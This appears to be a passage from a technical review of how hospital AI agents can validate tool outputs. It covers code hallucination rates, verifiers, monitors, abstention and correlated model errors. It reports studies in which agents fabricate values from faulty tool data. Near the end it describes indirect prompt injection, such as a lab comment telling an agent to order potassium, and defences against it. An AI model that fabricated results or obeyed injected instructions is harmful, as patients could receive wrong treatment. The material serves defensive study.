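The note "the patient denies chest pain" contains a real symptom with a valid code, but the patient doesn't have it. "Mother had diabetes" and "pneumonia in 2019" also contain real conditions, but the first is a relative's and the second is in the past. For coded diagnoses, FHIR has fields that can mark a condition as refuted or resolved, and the harness can read these directly. Free text requires a separate check of the words around the term.

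*Hybrid-Code v2* (2025) describes a system that puts each proposed ICD-10 code through five checks in sequence, any of which can reject it. The first looks up the code in the official codebook. The next three look for supporting words in the document, a denial of the diagnosis, and a mismatch in time. The last looks for conflicts with other codes, using ICD-10's list of diagnoses that coders should never record together.

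A yes-or-no decision may be too crude for this kind of evidence. In *KREL* (2026), a language model compares each candidate code with the note and rates it as supported, possible or not supported. It can also reject all the candidates. The system keeps codes rated supported or possible, which is reasonable when the aim is to minimize missed codes. An agent that drafts drug orders would be safer treating a "possible" diagnosis as unconfirmed.

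### How often do language models get codes wrong?

Some tools are language models that read notes and return codes, and an agent may also write a code from memory when it searches a record. In 2024, Soroush and colleagues gave several models the official descriptions of billing codes and asked for the codes. According to *AI integration in nephrology*, GPT-4 did best, but it gave the exact code for only 45.9% of descriptions in ICD-9-CM, an older US version of ICD, and 33.9% in its successor, ICD-10-CM. Llama 2 70B scored below 3%. The models often produced a code for a related condition, and sometimes one that didn't exist.

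*AI integration in nephrology* reports 99% accuracy for ChatGPT 4.0 on ICD-10 codes for kidney disease. This figure may be high because of the codes chosen, since Soroush and colleagues found that models did better on common codes with short descriptions. Accuracy in one specialty therefore doesn't reliably predict accuracy in another.

Newer models still invent medical codes. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on a set of hospital discharge summaries. Each model had to give SNOMED CT codes for phrases in the text without looking them up. Between 10.9% and 19.3% of the codes they produced did not exist, depending on the model and the set-up. When each distinct code was counted only once, the range rose to between 19% and 55%, because the models invented many different codes but repeated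 most of them only a few times.

In one set-up, the researchers marked the phrases in advance, so the model only had to supply the codes. The results show that checking that a code exists can establish little. The middle column can be derived from the other two.

| Model | Code doesn't exist | Real code, but the wrong one | Right code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.3% | 55.9% | 29.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 41.1% | 45.3% |
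| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 41.9% | 38.8% |

A lookup would remove every code in the first column, but only 52% of Claude Opus 4.6's remaining codes and 35% of GPT-5.2's would be right.

The reported share of wrong codes is probably too high. Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing product, and they used that product to produce many of the reference answers. They acknowledge that this favours their system. A model's answer would count as wrong if it was slightly broader than the product's, even if a doctor would accept either. The figures for non-existent codes don't have this problem because they depend only on the official list.

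Most invented codes were easy to detect because the last digit of a SNOMED CT code is a check digit, which software can calculate from the other digits. In the test with marked phrases, 34.5% of the distinct codes from Claude Opus 4.6 did not exist, and 34.1% broke the rules for how a code is built, nearly always because the check digit was wrong. A few lines of code would therefore catch nearly all the nonexistent codes without access to SNOMED CT. The paper concludes that only about a third of the erroneous codes break these rules, which doesn't match its own tables.

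Real codes that are out of date or out of place are harder to catch. Depending on the set-up, 3.6% to 4.7% of the distinct codes were inactive (retired by SNOMED CT). Others came from extensions, additions that a country or company makes for its own use. Claude Opus 4.6 mixed codes from the UK's National Health Service with codes from Kaiser Permanente, a US health company. A hospital's server may not recognise such codes even though they are genuine.

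The phrases that led to the most invented codes were mostly short abbreviations for blood tests, such as MCV, the average volume of a red blood cell. GPT-5.2 sometimes returned a LOINC code instead of a SNOMED CT code. In one case it gave the correct LOINC code for MCV, and in another it gave the code for the largest dimension of a tumour; both codes are active.

All three models also invented a larger share of distinct codes when the researchers marked the phrases to code than when the models chose and quoted the phrases themselves. This is probably because a model that chooses its own phrases can skip those it has no code for. If so, an output schema that requires a code for every diagnosis could lead the model to invent one, so the schema should allow an empty value.

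### Near misses in diagnosis codes

A wrong ICD code is often close to the right one. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) found that most near misses in ICD-10-CM happen in the last one or two levels of the hierarchy, where codes specify details such as the side of the body. The paper's verification step compares a proposed code with neighbouring codes. In one example this led to the correct code for pain in the left knee, M25.562, but in another it led to a closer code that was still wrong.

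The models also added unnecessary codes. For example, they coded difficulty walking for a patient whose displaced spinal disc already explained it. An agent could mistake the extra code for a second, unexplained problem and propose more tests.

Some scoring methods count nearly correct codes as correct. *Extracting Cardiorespiratory Symptoms From Clinical Notes Using Open-Weight Large Language Models* reports F1 scores of 0.87 for gpt-oss-120B and 0.69 for Llama 3.3-70B on 500 notes, but it compares only the first three characters of each code. The codes for left knee pain and right knee pain both begin with M25, so they would count as the same answer.

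Codes that people entered aren't a perfect reference either. According to *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models*, ICD-10 has more than 74,000 codes, and earlier work put human coding error rates as high as 20%. An agent that retrieves a diagnosis code from the record may therefore receive one that exists in ICD-10 but was wrong for the patient when it was entered.

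### Does looking up the code help?

Born and colleagues also tested retrieval, in which software searches a database and gives the model the results. The model first listed the phrases to code. For each one, the software found the five SNOMED CT names with the most similar meaning, and the model chose among them. Invented codes almost disappeared. GPT-5.2 produced none, and each Claude model produced one. The share of inactive codes fell below 1%.

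But the models also found fewer of the right codes. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6. Precision is the share of the model's codes that were right, and recall is the share of the reference codes that it found.

| Set-up | Codes that don't exist | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 10.9% | 68.5% | 55.3% |
| With retrieval | 0.003% | 20.4% | 25.5% |

The right code was probably often missing from the five candidates, since an abbreviation such as MCV has little in common with the full name of the test. Another measure, based on the overlap between the model's coded passages and the reference passages, rose from 9.0% to 14.6%, so the loss is not clear-cut. Born and colleagues also did not try to tune the search, and a better one might find the right code far more often, so these results show the weakness of one simple design.

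Developers who measured only how often the retrieval system invented codes would consider it nearly perfect, even though four out of five of its codes did not match the reference answers.

Older methods can only choose codes from a fixed list, so they don't invent any. KIRI, a dictionary-based program that Born and colleagues retrained on their data, reached a precision of 77% and a recall of 78%. Amazon's commercial service also invented no codes, but 3.5% of its distinct codes were inactive. Its first choice was often too broad, such as "Adverse reaction" instead of "Adverse reaction to drug". An agent that has to avoid a particular medicine needs to know that the reaction was to a drug.

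*Large language models as medical code selectors* reports more favourable results for lookup. It tested 33 models on a primary care classification, with search results in the prompt. Most models invented almost no codes, and 28 of them reached an F1 score above 0.8. The researchers thought the search results might explain this, but they didn't test the same models without them. The models also chose codes too readily, in some examples even for unintelligible text.

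A search tool therefore needs a way to return "no match". For the misspelled buspirone, "no match" would be more useful than bupropion, because the agent could ask the clinician what they meant. Born and colleagues suggest connecting models to specialised coding tools through the Model Context Protocol, but they did not test this.

### Do models notice entities that don't exist?

A tool may return an invented drug, device or organism, for example because another model wrote the text it retrieved. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, tested how models respond to such false details. They put 100 questions about orthodontics to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, none of which had access to search or other tools. Forty-five questions contained something invented, such as a nonexistent bracket system, sometimes listed among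 real ones.

In 98 (44%) of the 225 answers to these 45 questions, the model described a non-existent appliance or device at length and without expressing doubt. This rate applies only to a test built to mislead models. Allaf and Ozcan judged that 65 (13%) of all 500 answers could have changed a patient's treatment, but they devised that classification and nobody else has validated it.

The models tended to make these more serious errors on the same questions, with a within-question correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean they always failed together. A second general-purpose model would therefore be a weak check on the first. A catalogue of real appliances would be more reliable because it would not contain an invented name, however convincing the question was.

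Models vary widely in this ability. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented microbe names and explicitly allowed them to answer that a species was unknown. The models treated the species as real in 33.6% of cases, with rates of 0.5% for GPT-5 nano and 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. Some models can evidently recognise an unfamiliar name, but a hospital would have to test its own model to find out whether it can.

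A lookup can't detect a false statement about a real entity. If a note says a patient takes twice their actual dose of a real drug, every code in the note can still be valid. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* describes a 2026 study in which Omar and colleagues ran 3.4 million prompts, some with real discharge notes, across 20 models. Existing safety filters could not reliably separate true claims from fabricated ones in familiar clinical language.

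### When valid data fails the check

Terminology checks also reject correct data. HL7 warns that validation in a live system can lose critical information, because the software may discard a whole record over one unexpected value. Suppose an intensive care unit's analyser reports a potassium of 7.8 under the hospital's own test code. A strict validator would not find that code in LOINC and could block the result, even though the patient needs immediate treatment.

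Local codes like this one are a common reason for false rejections. The hospital can keep a table that maps each local code to a standard one, but someone has to update the table whenever the laboratory adds a test. A wrong entry would also affect every result with that code.

New drugs cause a similar problem. The National Library of Medicine issues RxNorm monthly, and its status function returns "Unknown" for a code that has never appeared in a release. A hospital that updates its copy only twice a year could therefore reject a drug that came onto the market between updates. Sugihara and colleagues point out that retrieval has the same weakness, because an outdated database can lead the model to the wrong code.

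Old records can fail validation because their codes have since been retired. RxNorm lists Avandamet, a diabetes drug, as obsolete. Its code was last active in the June 2017 release, but a patient may have taken the drug in 2012. An obsolete code should block a new prescription but not a drug history. HL7's operation accepts a date, so the server can check whether a code was valid when the doctor treated the patient. Replacement codes also need checking, because a retired code can have several and some may be inactive. RxNorm replaced the code for Symmetrel capsules with two others, one for the generic drug and one for the brand, and only the generic code is active.

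HL7 also describes a setting that forces a server to use a particular version of a terminology. It warns that this has "obvious safety issues", because the resulting list of codes can be wrong.

A code's name can change between versions. HL7's published page lists code 1963-8 as bicarbonate "in Serum", while a newer draft lists it as bicarbonate "in Serum or Plasma". A strict comparison of names could therefore reject a correct result. The draft offers a lenient setting that accepts a code even when its name is wrong, so it would accept the bicarbonate code with the name "Potassium". It seems safer to accept a list of known older names and keep the check strict for everything else.

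Abbreviations are hard to verify because they can have several valid meanings. "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulphate, and all three have codes. The surrounding text often shows which one is meant. If it doesn't, the harness should keep the original abbreviation and ask the clinician, because once software replaces "MS" with a code, the next reader can't see that the meaning was uncertain.

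A language model that checks entities can also be too strict. Born and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to filter their reference codes, and it flagged 13% of the codes their product had assigned. Some of these were mistakes, such as a hospital admission code for the phrase "he admitted". But the model also removed valid codes from phrases such as "no vomiting", apparently because it treated a denied symptom as a coding error.

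Many of these false rejections happen because software treats "not found" as "wrong". HL7's *Requirements for Servers* forbids this when a server holds only part of a terminology. If such a server can't find a code, it must report that it cannot determine whether the code is valid. A harness could apply the same rule to everything it looks up by recording each entity as confirmed, contradicted or unknown. The potassium result of 7.8 with the local test code would then reach the clinician at once, with a note that the software could not confirm the test.

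## How can a plausible result be checked against other evidence?

The false potassium of 2.9 can pass the schema, anomaly and entity checks, so the harness has to compare it with other evidence.

| Method | What it needs | When it would expose the 2.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Match the result to the request | The clinician's task, and a result that names its patient, test and date | The call asked for something else |
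| Recompute the result | The complete raw data and the right formula | The 2.9 is a calculated value, such as an average |
| Trace it to the original record | Access to the laboratory's own system | Software changed the number after the laboratory released it |
| Query an independent source | A separate measurement | The sample or the analyser was at fault |
| Ask a second model | Relevant evidence, and a model that judges it well | The evidence contradicts the 2.9 |

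The right method depends on where the error began. If a fault in the tool changed 4.1 to 2.9, the laboratory's record still contains 4.1, so looking it up reveals the error. If saline from a drip diluted the sample, the laboratory's record also contains 2.9, so checking the record would confirm the wrong value.

### Does the result answer the question?

A tool can return accurate data for the wrong request. Gurram (2026) measured how much harm this does in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, using simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. After the agent had written its first call, software replaced one argument (a value in the request) with a wrong one that still fitted the schema. For example, it might replace London with Manchester, or one patient's number with another's. The tool then answered the altered call correctly. The fault was therefore in the call,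 unlike in Sun and colleagues' study, where a broken calculator received the right sum and returned the wrong answer.

Gurram compared runs of the same task by the same model with and without the altered argument.

| Pairs of runs | Wrong without the fault | Wrong with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,085 pairs, seven models | 52.4% | 74.5% |
| The 376 pairs in which the altered run had no failed calls | 26.3% | 71.0% |

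The overall increase of 22 points probably understates the danger, because some models seldom used the tools. Gemini-2.0-Flash ran no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, so there was usually no call to corrupt. The lower row avoids this problem, but it selects pairs by what happened in the altered run, so it describes those pairs and doesn't cleanly estimate the effect. In that group, agents solved 277 tasks without the fault and got 186 of them wrong with it. It was rare for an agent to notice the wrong city or patient and repeat the call.

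The models made many errors even without any fault, partly because the test harness didn't show them the schemas for the tools' arguments. When Gurram added the schemas, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. The models are also no longer current, so the size of the effect may not carry over to newer agents.

These figures come from a re-scoring of 33,583 recorded runs by 13 agents. Earlier versions of the study had used language models to compare each answer with a reference text, but the references only described the task, as in "Weather analysis for Mumbai". A model given such a reference can't tell whether a temperature is for Mumbai. For the re-scoring, Gurram wrote software that recomputed what the tools should have returned and checked the calls, their arguments, any changes to stored data and the values in the answer. On the same 1,085 pairs, a panel of three language models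 had found that errors rose by only 2.5 points.

A hospital could target this fault, like Ghafouri's altered patient numbers, by comparing each result with the clinician's task rather than with the tool call. Gurram tried this kind of check on recorded runs. It separated altered runs from normal ones, but partly because of how the test worked, so Gurram presents it only as a direction for later work.

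Matching also fails if the result doesn't name its subject. When a drug interaction checker returns only "no interaction found", the harness can't check which two drugs the tool compared. A hospital could require every clinical tool to name the patient, drug or test in its output, using the data the tool actually looked up.

### Can software recompute the answer?

Some wrong answers are easy to detect because the agent states a number that no tool returned or adds up the numbers incorrectly. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) built a monitor that looks for both errors.

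The test environment has real files, databases, a command line and a local web server. Agents use eight tools to complete 30 tasks, such as finding the total revenue in a table. Software injects one of nine faults at a chosen call, and the run then ends in a correct answer, an honest failure or a fabrication. In an honest failure, the agent reports that it could not get the data or gives no result. In a fabrication, it states a wrong or unsupported value as fact. Four agents completed 2,100 runs with an assigned fault. Depending on the model, they answered correctly in 19% to 68% of runs and fabricated in 6% to 26%.

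The type of fault had more influence on fabrication than the choice of model. The table shows four of the nine faults.

| What the tool returned | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data, with no error message | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| A timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| A refusal of permission | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

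In one run, the tool returned half the rows of a table, and the agent added them up and reported a total of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion, meaning that the agent accepts faulty data when it first receives it and bases its answer on it. When a call returned partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. To test the effect of the content, the researchers kept the tool and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with partial data, compared with 16.0% when the tool reported that the data was unavailable.

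A hospital agent could fail in the same way if a search for potassium results returned only the older half. The latest value returned might be a genuine 2.9 from last month, and the missing half might contain today's 4.1.

The monitor has two parts. Once an error message appears, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) reviews each step and can send the agent a correction, for example to stop repeating a call that will never work. When the agent submits its answer, the monitor runs up to four checks:

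1. If the answer contains no value that software can check, the agent has to restate it.
2. For sums, averages and counts, software recalculates the result from the rows the tools returned.
3. Software rejects the answer if none of its main values appears in any tool output or matches the recalculation.
4. A language model checks whether the agent answered a different question from the one in the task.

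After a rejection, the agent can revise its answer and submit it once more.

| Outcome | No monitor | Final checks by software only | Full monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Fabrication | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Honest failure | 37.1% | 31.9% | 33.0% |

These gains are substantial, but reviewing the steps took an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run, compared with 11 steps by the agent itself. The monitor also rejected some correct answers because, when recalculating, it misinterpreted tasks that required a derived value, such as a converted total. With the monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points, while its fabrication rate fell by 6.9 points.

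When data was incomplete, the monitor reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Incomplete data produces no error message, so the monitor never intervened in 224 of 324 such runs. Recalculating doesn't help either, because the agent's total is correct for the rows it received. An instruction never to invent values lowered fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but didn't lower it when data was incomplete. A separate request for the number of matching rows would be a better defence, as long as the fault doesn't also affect the count.

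The false 2.9 would also pass the monitor, because the value appears in a tool output and an answer that repeats it is therefore fully supported. The monitor tests whether the agent reports its tool outputs faithfully, but it is given no evidence about whether those outputs are correct.

### Is a check better than chance?

Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers. A system that abstains more often gives fewer wrong answers, even if it chooses which questions to skip at random. A fair test of a check therefore compares it with random abstention at the same coverage.

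One monitor in Gurram's study fails this test. Its simple rules use no language model and run in about seven microseconds. They make the agent abstain after a second failed call, or when its answer contains a number that no tool returned. With GPT-4o-mini, the monitor cut coverage to 66.5% and lowered the share of tasks with a wrong answer from 55.8% to 32.8%. Random abstention at the same coverage would have lowered it to 37.1%, so only about 4 of the 23 points came from choosing which tasks to abstain on.

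Even those 4 points disappeared in the re-scoring. The monitor abstained on 186 of 475 tasks. Without the monitor, the agent had answered 100 of those 186 wrongly, but a random 186 tasks would have included about 130 wrong answers. Some of this gap may be noise, because two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini disagree on about 15% of tasks. Still, there is no sign that the monitor could pick out wrong answers.

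One reason is that its number rule was too crude. It treated list numbering and parts of dates as invented values, so most of its abstentions were on tasks the agent had answered correctly. The rule for failed calls worked better in the original scoring, but a wrong argument doesn't trigger it if the call runs normally. It stopped 3.2% of runs with an altered argument and 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without one.

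### Why did the other monitor do better?

Kaynar and colleagues' monitor raised the share of runs that ended in a correct answer, which abstention alone cannot do. Agents gave a definite answer in 67.1% of runs with the monitor, compared with 62.9% without it, and the share of those answers that were wrong fell from 27.5% to 16.1%.

Probably the most important difference is that Gurram's monitor ends the task after an alarm, so every false alarm loses a correct answer, while Kaynar and colleagues give the agent another chance. An agent that was right can then defend its answer or submit it again. Kaynar and colleagues also check numbers more carefully. They reject an answer only if none of the main values has support, and they recalculate totals to avoid mistaking them for invented numbers.

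The tests also used different faults. Most in Kaynar and colleagues' test came with an error message that could alert the monitor, whereas Gurram's altered calls ran without any sign of trouble. On incomplete data, the closest match to those calls, the better monitor also achieved little.

Part of its advantage may have come from guidance rather than checking, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 was stronger than any of the agents it supervised and its corrections told them how to proceed. The weakest agent, Llama-3.1-8B, improved from 19% to 39% correct, while DeepSeek-V4 improved only from 68% to 74%. A hospital that already uses one of the strongest models might therefore see a smaller benefit.

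### How many right answers does abstention cost?

*Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (Song, Ward and colleagues, 2026) tested abstention, or declining to answer, on questions about an intensive care database. The agent translates each question into SQL, a language for querying databases. One small classifier uses the agent's reasoning, queries and results to estimate whether the database can answer the question, and another uses them to estimate whether the agent's answer is correct.

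With GPT-4o as the agent, coverage fell from 84% to 55% and the accuracy of the answers rose from 54% to 69%. The table converts these figures into answers per 100 questions and adds random abstention for comparison.

| System | Answered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 84 | 45 | 39 |
| Random abstention | 55 | 30 | 25 |
| With the classifiers | 55 | 38 | 17 |

Unlike Gurram's monitor, the classifiers clearly beat chance. Per 100 questions, they removed 22 wrong answers and about 7 right ones, while random abstention would have removed 14 wrong answers and 15 right ones.

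Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong answer costs λ points and an abstention scores 0. If the answer is right with probability p, giving it is worth p − λ(1 − p) on average. The system should therefore answer only if

p ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

The threshold is 0.5 when a wrong answer is as bad as a right one is good, and 0.9 when a wrong answer is nine times as bad. In the study, the estimate for GPT-4o passed 0.9 on only three of 2,101 questions, so at that threshold the system abstained from nearly all of them. This was still much better than letting the agent answer, but a clinician would get almost no use from such a system.

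The classifiers need training on past runs of the particular agent, so a hospital that changes its model has to collect new data. They also worked better on agents whose failures were obvious, and Song and colleagues warn that the signal may weaken as agents improve. A language model graded the answers for correctness, and its grades differed from those of human raters in 26% of a sample of the hardest cases. The classifiers assess only the agent's work, so they can't detect a false value in the database itself.

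### A verifier from another model family

A verifier is a program or model that checks a result it did not produce. *Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis* (Dehkalani, Shankaran and colleagues, 2026) describes CLEAR-Med, a system that combines software checks with a verifier from a different company's model family. CLEAR-Med answers research questions about 532 infants with suspected brain injury from a lack of oxygen around birth, using a database with about 1,300 variables for each infant.

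An OpenAI model writes an SQL query, runs it and drafts an answer. Software then checks that the query only reads data, that it uses the right group of patients and the right columns, and that the denominators, arithmetic, units and ranges are valid. If the draft passes, Claude reviews the question, query, result and draft, along with a list of clinical rules for that question. It can accept the draft, request a repair or abstain.

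Claude can't write a replacement number. The system allows one repair, which sends instructions back to the OpenAI model. That model has to write and run a new query and go through every check again. If the new attempt fails, or if the verifier is unavailable or returns an unreadable decision, the system gives no answer.

Dehkalani and colleagues prove that the system can't release an answer that violates a property a software check reliably tests. This follows directly from the design, because the system accepts only drafts that pass every check. The proof doesn't cover clinical judgements that nobody has turned into a check, and it assumes that the database is correct.

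Before any validation, the drafting model alone had a reported accuracy of 66.4%, with 83 of 125 attempts correct (25 questions, each asked five times). A ChatGPT model without database tools got 15 of 125 correct. The drafting model got every count right but only 30% of comparisons between groups. With only 25 questions, the plausible range for its overall accuracy is 48% to 83%, and the researchers had also used errors on these questions to improve the prompts.

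Dehkalani and colleagues do not report an abstention rate or any ablations, which are tests that remove one part of a system to see how much it contributes. They leave both to a later study, so there is no evidence yet that the software checks or the second model make CLEAR-Med's answers more accurate.

They do define the measures for that study. If C is coverage and A is the accuracy of the answers given, the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer is

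R = C × (1 − A)

If the system answered every question at 66.4% accuracy, R would be 33.6%. If it abstained on a random half of the questions, R would fall to 16.8% and A would not change. A later study that reported only R could therefore make a useless verifier look effective.

### How often is the verifier wrong?

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) examines every claim that a medical verifier rejected. GPT-5.4 answered 160 cardiology questions from memory. GPT-4.1-mini split each answer into claims and compared them with passages from European guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the rejected claims. The researchers ran the questions three times with each of four methods of searching the guidelines. The verifier rejected 606 claims on its first pass.

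| What the researchers found | Rejected claims |
|---|---|
| The claim was wrong | 284 (47%) |
| The claim agreed with the guideline | 235 (39%) |
| The claim was correct according to another source | 50 (8%) |
| The claim followed another version of the guideline | 37 (6%) |

Fewer than half of the claims the verifier rejected were genuine errors. Rewriting introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors that the verifier still rejected in the final answers. In some cases, the verifier wrongly rejected a correct claim, which led the model to replace it with a false one. CLEAR-Med reduces this danger by not letting the verifier supply a number, although a mistaken repair request could still turn a good query into a bad one.

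The verifier also missed errors. Any single run found 36% to 41% of the known errors, while three runs together found 71% to 80%. A doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts and found five wrong. After adjusting for how the researchers chose the claims, the estimated error rate is 3.2%.

Masimov and colleagues report that 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error. This is probably far too low, because it counts only errors that the verifier still rejected at the end. Each answer had about seven accepted claims. If 3.2% of those were wrong and the errors were spread evenly, about one answer in five would contain a mistake. That estimate is rough because it depends on five errors. All five were small, such as a heart rate threshold of 175 instead of 170.

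False rejections seem common in other designs too. In *PRIME* (2026), the same model judged a text again in a fresh context, without seeing its earlier answer, and the system kept a judgement only if both answers agreed. This rule removed most wrong judgements but also many correct ones.

A model's verdict can still be useful when software supplies the evidence. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a rare-disease diagnosis system in which a language model reviews evidence calculated by code. A confidence measure that included the model's verdict scored 0.782 at separating right from wrong diagnoses, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A statistical model that used the same evidence without the verdict scored 0.748. The modest gain suggests that the verdict added something the calculations lacked.

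Disagreement between verifiers may be more informative than one verifier's verdict. Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 review 300 claims that the original verifier had accepted, and it disputed 11. A doctor found 3 of those 11 wrong, compared with 2 of 89 randomly chosen claims that both models accepted. A hospital could have a person review disputed results first. But GPT-5.4 had also written the answers, so it may have been more likely to accept its own mistakes.

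### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on tasks in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. A verifier from a different model family helped more than having a model check its own work. Stronger models were more likely to accept a wrong solution if it came from themselves or a related model. This supports CLEAR-Med's choice of a verifier from another company.

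But models from different companies also share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues analysed more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even if different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors become more similar as their capabilities improve.

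Adding more models may therefore help less than expected. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the majority answer of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was correct on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar problem in forecasting, where the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

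None of these studies tested models that check tool outputs. For that task, the evidence matters more than the choice of model. If two models with completely different training both read a potassium of 2.9 from the same output, neither has evidence that the value is wrong.

### When are two sources independent?

Two sources are independent if an error in one doesn't make the same error more likely in the other. Suppose each source is wrong once in 100 results. If they are independent, both are wrong about once in 10,000 results, and they will rarely give the same wrong number. If one is a copy of the other, both are wrong once in 100 and they always agree, so their agreement adds no evidence that the value is right.

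Hospitals hold many copies of the same result. The laboratory's system sends the 2.9 to the patient's record, a research database copies the record overnight, and a doctor types the value into a note. An agent that searched all of these would find 2.9 four times but would have only one measurement. If the agent also writes the 2.9 into a summary and retrieves that summary a day later, it may mistake the original error for new evidence.

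A copy can still reveal an error introduced after it was made. If the laboratory's system contains 4.1 and the patient's record contains 2.9 for the same test, something went wrong between them. The harness should therefore track where each tool gets its data and which errors a comparison could detect.

Sample numbers help show whether two laboratory results are independent. Two values with the same sample number come from the same tube of blood, even if they appear in different databases. Different sample numbers are better evidence of independence but don't guarantee it, because a nurse may have drawn both samples from an arm with a drip, and the fluid can distort both results.

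The harness could first compare the potassium of 2.9 with the laboratory's record, which takes seconds. If the values match, the next steps are the dilution check on the rest of the panel and a fresh sample from the other arm. Until the new sample's result arrives, the agent should hold the order for 60 mEq and show the clinician the 2.9 marked as unconfirmed, as with the potassium of 7.8. Many wards have a bedside analyser that can measure potassium in a few minutes, which keeps the delay short.

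## Can validation stop instructions hidden in tool outputs?

Validation can remove many hidden instructions, and it works best when it replaces free text with numbers or fixed choices. But if the model has to read free text, no check can guarantee that the text is harmless, so the hospital also has to limit what the agent can do if an attack succeeds.

### How does a comment become a command?

The hostile comment from the earlier example, an instruction to order potassium despite a normal level of 4.1, passes the schema check. The harness then puts it in the model's context beside the clinician's task.

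Most software keeps instructions separate from data, but a language model receives both as one stream of text. According to *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026), a document that an agent reads enters its context with the same authority as the user's request. The model may therefore treat instructions hidden in the document as part of its task.

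In a direct prompt injection, the user types the malicious instruction. An indirect injection can come from sources including documents, web pages, logs and tool outputs, according to *NetInjectBench* (2026). In a hospital, the attacker could be anyone who can write to a text field, including someone using a stolen staff account.

Developers often put markers around data and tell the model to ignore any commands between them. The programmer Simon Willison argues that this can't unambiguously separate instructions from data.

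Besides the comment field, instructions could arrive in an error message, in the plain-text copy of a structured result, or in the collection time if the validator doesn't enforce the date format.

### How often does injected medical advice succeed?

The most widely quoted medical figure is a 94.4% success rate for prompt injection attacks, from Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*. They simulated 216 dialogues between patients and commercial language models, using software to insert malicious text. In the most dangerous scenarios, which included recommending drugs such as thalidomide during pregnancy, the attacks succeeded in 91.7% of trials.

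Asan Medical Center, where some of the researchers work, names GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro among the vulnerable models. *Medical LLMs Exposed to Prompt Injection Risks* reports that the manipulated advice often continued in later turns of the conversation. This suggests that one hostile comment could affect several of an agent's later steps.

*From Guardrails to Compilers*, by Zheng, Chua and colleagues, cites the result as a warning about clinical agents, but the study tested conversations with patients, not agents that read hospital records. The study also doesn't show how often real attackers get such text in front of a model. A hospital agent could be more or less vulnerable, depending on which text it reads and which tools it can use.

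### Removing fields and limiting length

The simplest defence is to give the model only the fields it needs. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) point out in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* that tools often return much more. An agent that needs only an email address may also receive a description and comments, and either could contain an instruction.

For the potassium task, the harness could leave the comment out of the model's input. This would block the hostile instruction, but also genuine warnings such as the note about burst red blood cells. The harness could still show the comment to the clinician.

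A length limit leaves less room for an attack and stops a huge result from filling the context. It is a weak defence on its own because a harmful instruction can be short. It can also cut off the end of a genuine comment, where the laboratory may have put a warning.

*AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends size limits for large outputs and a log entry whenever software shortens one, so that an agent doesn't unknowingly work from a partial response. For clinical use, the harness should also tell the model that text is missing, since agents in Kaynar and colleagues' tests often fabricated answers from incomplete data.

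The guidance also recommends removing internal system details from error messages. It gives general advice to sanitise tool outputs, but its specific steps for outputs cover errors and size, not how to find an instruction in an otherwise normal result.

### Replacing text with numbers and fixed choices

A stronger defence is to convert untrusted text into types of data that can't contain an instruction. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, divide the agent in two. A quarantined agent reads the untrusted text but can't take actions. The privileged agent that takes actions receives only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance.

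They tested the design on three tasks. In the shopping task, the quarantined agent read customer reviews and scored each one from 0 to 10 for how strongly it supported the product. An instruction hidden in a review could change a score, but couldn't reach the agent that made the purchase.

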